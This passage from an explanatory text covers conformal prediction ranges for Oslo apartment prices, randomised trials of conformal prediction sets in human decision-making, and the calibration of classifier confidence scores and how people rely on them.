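Even when exchangeability holds, the method guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all homes. In a city with two districts of equal size, the ranges could contain the price for 99% of homes in the first and 81% in the second, and the lender would still meet its promised 90%. The ranges would miss the price of nearly one in five homes in the second district, and those in the first would be wider than 90% coverage requires.

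This can easily happen when every home gets the same margin in kroner. *House Price Prediction with Confidence* (Hjort, 2022) covers Oslo sales from 2018 and 2019, when the average price per square metre ranged from 42,500 kroner in Stovner, the cheapest district, to 88,200 in Frogner, the most expensive. At those prices, an apartment of 63 square metres, the median size, would cost about 2.7 million kroner in Stovner and 5.6 million in Frogner. The margin of 760,000 kroner from the example is 28% of the first price and 14% of the second. If the model's percentage errors are about the same in both districts, most of the failures will be in Frogner.

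### Why nobody can promise 90% for every home

An owner would prefer ranges that contain the price 90% of the time for homes with exactly the same size, age, floor and location as theirs, which is called conditional coverage. Vovk proved in 2012 that, without assumptions about how prices behave, no method can guarantee this for every such combination unless its ranges are uselessly wide. Lei and Wasserman proved a version of the result in 2014, and Barber and co-authors later refined it.

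Tibshirani and colleagues give a new proof that shows where the difficulty comes from. Two imaginary cities have identical housing markets, except for apartments with one exact combination of features, down to the coordinates and the last fraction of a square metre. Such an apartment sells for close to the estimate in the first city, while in the second every price is equally likely. No past sale involved exactly this combination, so nobody could use the sales records to tell which city they were in. For a method to have guaranteed 90% coverage in both cities, it must therefore give a range wide enough for the second.

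The proof also shows that if prices can lie anywhere between zero and 30 million kroner, the range for this apartment must be at least 27 million kroner wide on average. If prices have no upper limit, the average width is infinite. A lender could do equally well without any data by giving the whole span of possible prices nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time.

One way around the result is to make assumptions about the data. If price rises in a straight line with each feature and the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, the textbook regression range has its stated coverage for every home. But this guarantee fails if the assumptions are wrong, and house prices rarely satisfy them. The other way is to guarantee coverage for large groups instead of for every home. The result concerns features measured so finely that no exact combination is likely to recur, so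 it doesn't prevent a developer from guaranteeing 90% coverage for each of a few large groups, such as the districts of a city.

A website would therefore misreport a conformal guarantee if it told an owner "we are 90% sure your apartment will sell in this range". Hullman and colleagues find the same mistake in applied research, where some papers call conformal ranges "personalized" or "individualized". They compare it to a common misreading of the 95% confidence interval, in which people apply the 95% to a single interval instead of the procedure that produced it. The website could more accurately say "ranges made this way contain the price for about 90% of the apartments sold in this city". That is less satisfying to read, but it shows the owner that the figure is about other people's apartments too.

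### Testing the ranges on 26,362 sales

Hjort and colleagues used 26,362 apartment sales from 2016 and 2017 across Oslo's 15 city districts. The average price was 4.28 million kroner, with district averages above 5 million in the north-west and around 3 million further east. The data included 16 features of each apartment, such as its size, floor, age and distance from the coast, but not its floor plan or the quality of its interior. The researchers divided the sales at random into equal thirds for training, calibration and testing, and repeated this 30 times. Their main model used gradient boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. Its estimates were within 10% of the sale price for 71% of apartments and within 20% for 93.8%.

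They compared four ways of scoring an error:

- The plain error in kroner gives every apartment a margin of the same size.
- The error divided by the estimate gives every apartment the same percentage margin.
- The error divided by a predicted error gives wider ranges where a second, simple model expects larger errors, judging by the apartment's size and the month of sale.
- Conformalized quantile regression starts from a model that predicts a low and a high price for each apartment, and then corrects both.

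As an example of the quantile method, suppose the model predicts that an apartment has a 5% chance of selling below 3.7 million kroner and a 5% chance of selling above 4.7 million. If the apartment is a calibration sale and sells for 4.9 million, its score is 0.2 million because the price is that far outside the band. If it sells for 4.6 million, its score is −0.1 million because the price is 0.1 million inside the band. The developer sorts these scores and picks the one at the 90% position, as before. If that score is 0.15 million, a new apartment with the same predicted band gets a range of 3.55 to 4.85 million. If the predicted bands were too wide, the chosen score is negative and the range shrinks.

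The researchers combined each score with four ways of choosing which calibration errors to use:

- Citywide calibration counts all of them equally.
- District calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, counts only errors from the apartment's own district.
- Spatial weighting counts every error but gives more weight to nearby sales. The weight is exp(−*d*²/*η*), where *d* is the distance to the sale and *η* sets how fast the weight falls. It fell to a half at 800 metres, which makes it one sixteenth at 1,600 metres.
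- Neighbourhood calibration counts only sales within a kilometre, all equally.

With spatial weighting, the developer sorts the errors as usual but adds up their weights until they reach 90% of the total. This gives each address its own margin.

Overall coverage was close to 90% for all 16 combinations. With nearly 8,800 sales each for calibration and testing, coverage would usually fall between about 89.3% and 90.7% by chance, and every combination was within the expected variation.

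Dividing the error by the estimate produced the narrowest ranges, with a median width of about 32% of the sale price, whichever calibration errors the researchers used. For an apartment at the average price, this means a range from about 3.6 to 5.0 million kroner, or 16% either way. If errors were normally distributed, that would correspond to an FSD of about 10%. Narrower ranges with the same coverage would require a better model or a better score. The plain error produced the widest ranges, especially with citywide calibration, and all three local methods clearly narrowed them.

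### Coverage across the districts

To compare districts, Hjort and colleagues measured how far each district's coverage was from 90%, above or below, and averaged these gaps. In the two-district example, both districts are nine points off, so the average gap is nine points. The paper plots the averages without giving percentages for individual districts, but the plot clearly shows how the methods rank.

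Before any local adjustment, the plain error had the most uneven coverage across districts, although its overall coverage was correct. District calibration reduced the unevenness most, which isn't surprising, since unevenness was measured across the same districts used for calibration. Spatial weighting also reduced it. The researchers then divided the map into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, ignoring district borders. On this finer scale, spatial weighting and neighbourhood calibration both gave more even coverage than district calibration. A district may contain quite different neighbourhoods, and district calibration averages over them.

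With citywide calibration, quantile regression already had much more uniform coverage across districts than the plain error, and local calibration hardly improved it. The researchers conclude that quantile regression is generally the best of the approaches. They also suggest that when weighting helps a lot, the model or the score may have missed a spatial pattern in prices. Much of the unfairness between districts therefore probably came from treating all errors alike, and developers can correct that in the score itself.

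Hjort's study of 29,933 sales from 2018 and 2019 gives actual widths, in millions of kroner, for ranges around the estimates of a similar kind of model:

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error divided by predicted error, citywide | 89.54% | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| Quantile regression, citywide | 90.25% | 1.79 | 1.23 |
| Quantile regression, by district | 90.40% | 1.85 | 1.25 |

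Quantile regression reduced the median width by almost a quarter but hardly changed the mean, so most owners would get a noticeably narrower range, while a minority would get a very wide one. Owners could then tell from the width whether their apartment is easy or hard to value. A range of 16% either way for everybody has the right coverage, but it doesn't distinguish between apartments, just as the model that gave all 100 patients a 30% risk didn't distinguish between patients. As Hjort expected, calibrating by district made coverage more consistent between districts, and it added 60,000 kroner to the mean width.

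The 2016–2017 study drew its calibration and test sales at random from the same two years, so it tested the ranges under nearly ideal conditions. The model allowed for the month of sale, but the researchers did not study how coverage holds up as prices drift. Hjort saw no clear trend in coverage during 2018 and 2019 and wanted to try a longer period with booms and busts. Eiendomsverdi, the Norwegian company that employs Hjort, owns the 2016–2017 data and has not made them public, so outsiders can rerun the code only on other sales. Neither study showed the ranges to owners.

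### The cost of calibrating by group

District calibration gives each district its own guarantee, but the errors used for each district must then come from sales in that district. Suppose only nine of the 19 sales in the example were in the new apartment's district. The position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the developer has to use the largest of the nine errors, and a single odd sale can set the range for everyone in the district. With eight sales, no finite 90% range is possible.

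A small calibration set also makes the result depend heavily on luck. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, while an owner gets ranges built from just one. The coverage that a given calibration set produces follows a known distribution (a beta distribution, if the errors have no ties), from which one can calculate how far it is likely to stray:

| Calibration sales | Error used | Coverage in nine out of ten draws |
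|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest | 72% to 99% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 77% to 98% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 85% to 94% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 88% to 92% |

A city the size of Oslo has enough sales to calibrate by district, but most Norwegian municipalities do not. *Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market* (Hjort, Williams and Pensar, 2024) used 84,975 sales from 2015 in 286 municipalities. Oslo had 18,028 sales, but 167 municipalities had fewer than 100, and the smallest had ten. The study used half of all sales for calibration, so a municipality with 100 sales would have about 50 errors to calibrate from. Weighting by distance doesn't solve this, because a rural home may have hardly any sales nearby.

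As a compromise, the researchers pooled municipalities where the model makes similar errors, even if they are far apart. Two university towns at opposite ends of the country, for example, might have similar housing markets. They used part of the calibration data to describe the spread of errors in each municipality, grouped municipalities with similar spreads, and used the rest to calibrate each group. This slightly weakens the guarantee. If the share of errors below any given size never differs by more than three percentage points between two municipalities in a group, coverage in each is at least 87% instead of 90%.

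Pooling municipalities into a suitable number of groups brought their coverage closer to 90% on average than calibrating once for the whole country or separately for each municipality. The places with the fewest sales benefited most, while coverage in the largest cities varied slightly more than with separate calibration. The average gap from 90% was still around eight points or more under every method, though much of that is due to chance. Even with perfect ranges, a municipality with only ten test sales would miss 90% by about seven points on average, so an owner there has no good way to check the ranges.

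A developer would also have to choose the number of groups. Between 10 and 20 usually worked best in the Norwegian data, but Hjort and colleagues found this from the test results. Two standard rules for choosing the number in advance gave only two to four groups.

### What coverage leaves out

Cotton argues that pooling errors has a drawback that more data cannot reduce. Suppose, for example, that half the homes in a city are easy to value, with errors spread evenly up to 100,000 kroner either way, and half are hard, with errors spread evenly up to 400,000. The 90% margin for the pooled errors is 320,000 kroner, and adding more calibration sales would not change it. It covers every easy home but only 80% of the hard ones. Separate margins of 90,000 kroner for easy homes and 360,000 for hard ones would cover 90% of each group, and would be narrower on average, at 225,000 kroner.

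Cotton measures the loss with the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecast for giving high probability to what actually happens. If a forecaster uses the pooled spread of errors as the forecast for every home, the average loss compared with a perfect forecast of each home's errors is

*I*(*R*; *X*)

Here *R* is the model's error, *X* is the home's features, and *I* is their mutual information, which measures how much the features help predict the error's size and direction. It is zero only if errors are spread equally for all homes. In the example it is about 0.38. In Cotton's betting interpretation of this figure, a gambler who knew which homes were easy to price, and bet against odds set from the pooled errors, would multiply their money by about 1.46 per bet in the long run.

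The argument applies only to methods that pool plain errors. Quantile regression and calibration by group use the home's features, so they can recover some of the loss. Cotton says the easiest way to do this is to divide the error by a predicted error. The Oslo results fit this well, since the plain error with citywide calibration had the widest ranges and the most uneven coverage. But the logarithmic score measures the quality of a complete price forecast, and an owner who only wants a range with the right coverage may not care about that. Cotton accepts that conformal prediction is often ideal when coverage is the goal.

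Tibshirani and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from theory. They show that any method whose coverage holds for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction. The narrowest ranges on average come from using the inverse of the probability density of the price, given the apartment's features, as the score. Nobody knows that density for real apartments, so developers have to estimate it, and conformal prediction doesn't provide that estimate.

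A single range also doesn't show the owner how likely each price inside it is. Hullman and colleagues make this point about prediction sets, which list possible answers without indicating how credible each one is. For prices, a developer can partly fix this by giving several ranges based on the same errors. In the example with 19 sales, the tenth smallest error gives a 50% range of 260,000 kroner either way, and the 16th gives an 80% range of 550,000 either way. The owner of the apartment valued at 4.2 million would learn that a price near 4.3 million is much more likely than one near 4.9 million. With plain errors, though, the owner of an unusual attic flat would get the same margins.

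## A randomised trial of conformal prediction sets

When the answer to a question is a category, such as which disease a patient has or which object is in a photo, conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, instead of a range. The list is usually longer when the model is less sure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested whether such sets help people answer correctly. The participants were paid volunteers, and none of the questions concerned their own lives.

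### What the volunteers saw

The researchers published their plan before collecting any data. They recruited 450 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and assigned each person at random to one task and one kind of help, with 50 people for every combination. The tasks were:

- Photos: identify an everyday object, photographed from an awkward angle, from a list of 20. The photo stayed on screen for only 0.22 seconds.
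- Comments: choose which of ten labels, such as gratitude or annoyance, best fits a comment from the discussion site Reddit.
- Names: choose which of 20 categories, such as politician or sports team, fits a highlighted name in a sentence from Wikipedia.

Everyone saw all the possible answers. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third also saw a conformal set. The second and third groups were given a coverage figure too. For example, for the comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", the screen gave a 92% probability that the answer was admiration, approval or optimism. The correct answer was optimism. The volunteers could choose an answer that wasn't on the shorter list. They didn't see the model's probability for each answer, or which answer ranked first.

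Each person practised on 20 examples, then answered either 100 questions about photos or 50 about comments or names. They saw the right answer after every response. Pay averaged £7.80 an hour, including a bonus for accuracy.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the lists of three contained the right answer on past examples, and then built conformal sets with the same coverage. On the new examples, the results were:

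| Task | Model's first choice was right | List of three contained the answer | Conformal set contained the answer | Average length of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Comments | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

The conformal sets were shorter but contained the right answer almost as often. For comments, their coverage was 2.6 points lower, which put the people using them at a slight disadvantage.

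### Accuracy and speed

On every task, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given lists of three. On the comments, they got 59.1% right on average, compared with 55.4%, or about two more comments out of 50.

To compare the tasks, the researchers calculated effect sizes, dividing the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the standard deviation, the typical spread of accuracy within a group. For the comments, the standard deviation was about 9 points, so a difference of 3.7 points is an effect size of 0.4.

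| Comparison | Photos | Comments | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of three over no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal set over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal set over list of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.4 means a randomly chosen person with conformal sets would outscore a randomly chosen person with lists of three about 61% of the time. With an effect of 0.7, this rises to 69%.

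If both kinds of help were equally good, a difference this large in favour of conformal sets would arise by chance with a probability of 0.01 for photos, 0.02 for comments and 0.0008 for names. These tests count only differences in the direction the researchers expected, but the probabilities stay below the usual threshold of 0.05 even when doubled to allow for both directions. It would also be surprising if chance alone produced differences in favour of the same group on all three tasks. The only comparison for which the probability was not below 0.05 was between lists of three and no help on the photos.

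The researchers departed from their plan twice. They replaced a collection of tweets with the Wikipedia sentences because many of the tweets weren't in English, and they used a simpler statistical test than the one they had announced. Neither change seems likely to have produced the result.

Conformal sets didn't consistently save time. People using them were clearly faster on the names, with an effect of 0.9 against both other groups. They were also fastest on the photos, but that difference could be due to chance. On the comments, people with no help were fastest. The time it takes to read a list may cancel out the time saved by having fewer answers to consider.

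### Why the sets helped

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain over lists of three to conformal sets being shorter on average and to their length showing how uncertain the model was. The trial can't separate these two effects. A cleaner test of the uncertainty signal would give everyone three answers and tell only some people whether the model's uncertainty was low or high.

A follow-up with 50 new volunteers offers weak evidence that the number of answers mattered a good deal. The researchers kept the same model for the comments but built less efficient sets, with an average of 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. Accuracy was 56.9%, only 1.5 points above the group with lists of three. More than half of the advantage disappeared, even though the length of the sets still varied with the model's uncertainty. At any given length, people did about as well as before, but fewer of the sets contained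 just one answer. With groups this small, a difference of two points could easily be chance.

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, because people could then tell which answer the model ranked first. They couldn't tell this from a list of three. On the comments, the top-ranked answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people given lists of three would have raised their accuracy by almost 12 points if they had known which answer it was and copied it. The trial therefore compared people who could often identify the model's top answer with people who never could. No group saw one answer with a confidence score, which is what many systems show.

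The model alone was also more accurate than people using its sets on comments and names. On the photos, even people without help were more accurate than the model. Professionals can be less accurate than a model too. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judging diseases of the voice box were right 49.8% of the time unaided and 56.8% after reviewing a card from an AI model, while the model alone was right for 71.4% of patients. That study did not test prediction sets. The same clinicians judged each case twice, so part of the gain might come from taking a second look.

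The sets also did harm in some cases, which the averages don't show. The photo model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people shown its sets tended to do worse on these than people with no help. Cresswell and colleagues warn that a model's bias against a group of people could carry over to decisions in the same way. A person affected by such a bias would be better off if the professional never saw the set.

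The volunteers chose an answer from the conformal set 95% of the time for photos, 92% for comments and 99% for names, close to the coverage figures on their screens. People given lists of three chose from them 97, 94 and 99% of the time. The researchers suggest that changes in a set's length may help people judge when to trust it. But the differences are only a point or two, and the lists of three for comments contained the correct answer 94% of the time, just as often as people chose from them. An overall rate also doesn't show whether people rejected the sets that lacked the correct answer.

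### Comparison with one answer and a confidence score

Zhang and colleagues (2024) included the missing group in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 599 Americans to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's first choice with a score, its first ten choices with scores, or a conformal set with 95% coverage. They could search for any other label, and they earned 25 cents for each correct label. Twelve of the 16 images were heavily distorted, with effects such as blur or snow, to imitate conditions new to the model.

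Average accuracy was 41% with no prediction, 63% with one answer and its score, 64% with ten answers and their scores, and 66% with conformal sets. Any prediction helped a great deal, but its form made little difference. Every display showed people which answer the model ranked first, unlike in Cresswell's trial, and this may be one reason why the sets had a smaller advantage here. All three groups that saw predictions were also more accurate than the model, whose first choice was right for only about 58% of this mix of images.

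The small average difference conceals large ones in opposite directions:

| Images | Average set length | One answer with score | Ten answers with scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

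The easy images are those the model handled well, and its first choice was right for all of them, so the extra answers in a set could only distract people. Sets were more useful where the first choice was usually wrong. In the third row, the first choice was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people with no prediction, who got 23.6% right. In the last row, people with no prediction got 52.2% right, and even the conformal sets did not improve on that.

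Large prediction sets are hard to use. For hard undistorted images, people's accuracy with conformal sets fell from 74.2% when the sets averaged 8 labels to 52.8% when they averaged 51.5, although 90% of the sets contained the right label in both cases. Harder images may account for part of the fall. When people with sets got an undistorted image wrong, the set had contained the right label 60% of the time.

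Zhang and colleagues chose equal numbers of easy and hard images, so the overall averages would differ for a more typical mix. The prediction sets kept at least 90% coverage on the distorted images they picked, which conformal prediction doesn't guarantee when new cases differ from past ones. We don't know how people would do with sets whose coverage fell below that level. The scores beside the single answers were unreliable for distorted images, so the experiment did not test a well-calibrated score in difficult conditions.

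### Making people choose from the set

A designer could also forbid people to choose an answer outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this strict rule with a lenient one that added the option "Other". In the study, 2,751 volunteers sorted images with visual noise into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck, giving 194,407 answers in total. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 84.8% of the time.

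People were more accurate under the strict rule at every coverage level that worked reasonably well. Under the lenient rule, people seldom found the right answer when the set lacked it, and more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This only partly explains the difference, because some of those mistakes were wrong choices within the set, which the strict rule wouldn't prevent.

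Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also chose the coverage level that made people most accurate, instead of fixing it at 90 or 95%. Sets with high coverage are long and difficult to choose from, but lowering the coverage means the right answer is missing more often. Testing every level on enough people would be slow, so the researchers assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a long set would also have picked it from a shorter set containing it. One response then gives information about many coverage levels. Nobody can test this assumption on an individual, because the same person can't see an image for the first time twice. But on average, people were more accurate with shorter sets that contained the answer, except on very easy images.

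The strict rule has a serious drawback for an affected person. If the set lacks the right diagnosis, a doctor bound by it will be wrong, even if they would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and propose a way to limit how often it happens. Using answers from two earlier experiments, they found that tightening the limit on harm somewhat reduced accuracy.

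Some later research has simulated the people using the sets. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, used existing human labels to work out whose answers to combine when several people choose from the same set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two users identifying plants and animals, one who always finds the right species if the set contains it and one who picks from the set at random. The first user is unrealistically accurate, since Zhang's volunteers often overlooked a right answer in the set. *Conformal Policy Control* (March 2026) still relied on experiments from 2023 and 2024 as its evidence that prediction sets help people.

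### A patient with two possible diagnoses

Suppose a patient sends a photo of a skin patch to an online clinic, and the reply lists two possible diagnoses, melanoma and psoriasis, with 90% coverage. The patient will probably take this to mean a 90% chance of having one of the two. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a set of two diseases this way, as did the screens in Cresswell's trial. But the 90% is an average, as it was for price ranges, and sets of two might contain the right diagnosis more or less often than that. A developer can check coverage for sets of different sizes. In Zhang's experiment, it stayed between about 95 and 98% for both short and long sets.

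Even if the 90% holds for sets of two, the patient still has to decide about a biopsy. Since a set doesn't show which diagnosis is more credible, Hullman and colleagues argue that it leaves this choice undefined, whereas a calibrated probability leads directly to a decision. Suppose that missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as having an unnecessary biopsy, and that a biopsy would catch a melanoma in time. If the chance of melanoma is *p* and the only alternative is psoriasis, the expected costs are:

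- No biopsy: 10 × *p*
- Biopsy: 1 × (1 − *p*)

The biopsy is the better choice when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A patient with a 60% chance of melanoma should have the biopsy, and a patient with a 6% chance should not. But if the clinic's method lists every condition that is at least 5% likely, both patients get the same list.

People could estimate the chance of melanoma in different ways. The patient might divide the 90% equally and conclude that it is 45%. A doctor who knows that psoriasis is four times as common as melanoma among such patients might divide the 90% in that ratio and get 18%. Both would choose the biopsy. Another doctor might look up 200 past patients who received this same list, find that 16 of them had melanoma, estimate the chance at 8%, and decide against a biopsy. The last method is the soundest, but a clinic with those records could have given the patient the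 8% directly.

One reply is that sets suit people who want to guard against the worst outcome. Such a person works out the worst result each action could have under any diagnosis in the set, then picks the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is a loss of 10 without a biopsy and 1 with one, so the patient has the biopsy without needing a probability. Hullman and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Kiyani and co-authors that this is the best rule for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit the worst case. Hullman's group accepts that the rule may be reasonable in medicine.

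For the patient with a 6% chance of melanoma, this caution means a biopsy with an expected loss of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for going without. Many patients would gladly accept the higher expected loss for the reassurance. But the rule protects them only from diseases in the set. If 2% of the clinic's patients have melanoma, the sets could omit melanoma for every one of those patients and still have 98% coverage.

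Developers can instead build sets that limit severe errors. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method for this and tests it on three kinds of medical images. The method could certify a 5% limit on severe errors for COVID-19 images and for a collection of skin images, but it could not certify a 1% limit for any of the three because the data contained too few severe cases. Even if a test finds no errors, ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 severe cases, and more if the developer checks several claims at once.

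Hullman and colleagues point out that probabilities have a limitation too, because a calibrated probability is a safe basis for a decision only if the person deciding knows nothing relevant that the model lacks. If the patient knows that the patch has doubled in size in a month, which a single photo can't show, then 6% is probably too low. Calibrated probabilities are therefore easiest to act on when the doctor has no extra information, but in those cases Hullman and colleagues expect the model to make better decisions by itself. A clinic may still want a doctor involved for reasons of liability.

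The experiments can't settle this dispute because they scored every mistake alike. A volunteer who mistook a bandage for a blanket lost no more than one who mistook a battery for a bottle, so volunteers had no reason to guard against one error more than another. This is partly why Hullman and colleagues object to measuring decisions by accuracy. A trial could test the cautious use of sets by penalising volunteers ten times as much for missing one category as for a false alarm.

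## Confidence scores shown beside a prediction

Many systems give one answer with a confidence score, such as "psoriasis, 87%", instead of a prediction set. A patient could use the score to decide about a biopsy if it is calibrated, meaning that about 87% of the answers scored 87% are correct. But the score usually comes straight from the classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories), and the calculation does not guarantee calibration.

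### How a classifier arrives at 90%

A neural network classifier first computes a number for each possible answer, with larger numbers for answers that fit the case better. The software then turns these numbers into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For a yes-or-no question, if *a* is the number for yes and *b* the number for no,

probability of yes = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

When there are more than two possible answers, the denominator has one term for each. The answer with the highest probability becomes the prediction, and its probability becomes the confidence score. Other classifiers calculate the score differently. A random forest, for example, averages the results of many decision trees.

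Suppose a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it outputs 3.0 for yes and 0.8 for no. Since exp(3.0) is about 20.1 and exp(0.8) is about 2.2, the probability of yes is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.2), or about 90%, and the screen shows "more than $50,000, 90%".

Nobody has yet checked whether predictions given that 90% score are right 90% of the time. Training rewards a network for putting more probability on the right answers to its training examples. Once it gets nearly all of them right, it can still improve on this measure by putting even more probability on those answers, which makes it more confident without making it more accurate on new cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration could get worse even while networks made fewer errors. A hospital that bought the classifier with the fewest errors could therefore end up with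 less reliable confidence scores.

### Correcting the score on held-out cases

The same paper recommended a remedy called temperature scaling, which it found to be the simplest method and often the most effective. As *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) sets it out, the developer divides all the network's numbers by one positive constant *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

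probability of yes = exp(*a*/*T*) / (exp(*a*/*T*) + exp(*b*/*T*))

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence scores, and one below 1 raises them. To choose the temperature, the developer needs held-out cases with known answers, like the sales used to calibrate a conformal price range. The best temperature is the one that gives those answers the highest probability overall.

Suppose the developer has 100 held-out people for whom the network's two numbers are 2.2 apart, as in the example. The network gives each prediction a score of 90%, but only 75 of the predictions are right. The score that best fits these results is 75%, which requires the numbers to be ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, apart. That is half of 2.2, so *T* is 2. For the next person with 3.0 and 0.8, dividing by *T* gives 1.5 and 0.4, and the screen shows 75%.

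The prediction is still "more than $50,000", because halving both numbers doesn't change which is larger. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy. With only two possible answers, it also doesn't change discrimination, which is how well the scores separate good predictions from bad ones, because the person with the higher score before the correction still has the higher score afterwards.

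Temperature scaling also applies the same temperature to every prediction. A *T* of 2 turns 99% into 91% and 60% into 55%. If the predictions marked 99% were right 97% of the time, the correction that fixed the 90% scores would make those scores too low. A temperature that suits applicants as a whole may also leave the scores too high for a small group of them, much as a price range can have the right coverage for a city but the wrong coverage for one district. The correction also assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

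### People follow the score without becoming more accurate

Even a calibrated confidence score may not help the person who sees it. Researchers measure its effect in three ways that are easy to confuse: trust (what people report feeling about the system), reliance (whether they act on its output), and accuracy (whether their final answers are right).

An early experiment found that showing confidence scores had a clear effect on reliance but none on accuracy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, paid 72 online workers to guess whether people in American census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people with each characteristic earned that much. They made a guess, received help from an AI model, and then chose between their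 own answer and the model's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right "on individuals similar to this one". The researchers checked that these figures were calibrated and picked equal numbers of cases from each band of confidence between 50 and 100%, so low-confidence cases were more common than usual.

People who saw the confidence score switched to the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. People who didn't see the score relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case before seeing the model's answer.

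But the final answers were no more accurate with the score than without it. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than the workers even when it was least confident. If a model is right 55% of the time on such cases and a person 52%, the person becomes less accurate by rejecting the model's doubtful answers. When the model was most confident, the score could have helped workers who disagreed with it, but few workers disagreed.

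Zhang and colleagues suggest that a confidence score would help more when the person knows something the model doesn't. They tested this by withholding marital status from one version of the model and telling participants so. This didn't change how much they relied on the model, but that version was almost as accurate as the full one, so knowing more gave them little advantage. The participants were also judging other people's incomes, not their own. Someone reading a prediction about themselves often has a bigger advantage, like a patient who knows that a skin patch has doubled in size.

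### A small gain in a larger study

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, found that showing people a prediction's uncertainty improved their accuracy. Their 445 paid volunteers judged 40 people each, deciding whether someone had a high income, was a good credit risk or would pass a school course. Some volunteers had no help, some saw a random forest's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a dial showing its uncertainty. The prediction alone improved accuracy a great deal, and adding the dial improved it further (p = 0.049).

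The extra gain is about 0.27 standard deviations, calculated from the published statistics. A randomly chosen person with the dial would outscore one without it about 58% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had 36 people who saw scores and 36 who didn't, so they would have detected an effect this small only about one time in five. The two studies are therefore compatible, and scores most likely help a little.

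The dial also made people better at judging their own answers, so the ones they felt sure of were more often right. But only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty, and 2 of the 150 who saw only the prediction, scored higher than they would have by copying the model every time.

Marusich and colleagues attribute the gain to the quality of their uncertainty figures. For each person in the data, they made 100 copies with slightly altered details, ran the model on all of them, and showed the resulting probabilities. They then checked these probabilities using the Brier score, the squared gap between probability and outcome, and found low scores where the model was right and high scores where it was wrong. This is weak evidence of that quality, because the pattern would have appeared even if the probabilities were badly calibrated. With two possible answers, the model is right whenever it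 gives the true answer a probability above one half, which is exactly when the squared gap is below 0.25. The researchers warn that their method would be "reckless and naive" in a real system, where nobody knows the right answers in advance.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately showed some people inaccurate confidence scores. Paid volunteers looked at photos and said whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer, with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and could change their own answers. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Each group had 42 people.

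A second experiment repeated this with 126 new people and gave them a warning. Before ten practice photos, they read whether their AI's scores were too low, about right or too high, and during the practice they found out which answers were correct. In both experiments, the researchers then measured how people did on 30 further photos:

| Average score shown | Switched to the AI's answer, no warning | Gain in accuracy, no warning | Switched, with warning | Gain, with warning |
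|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

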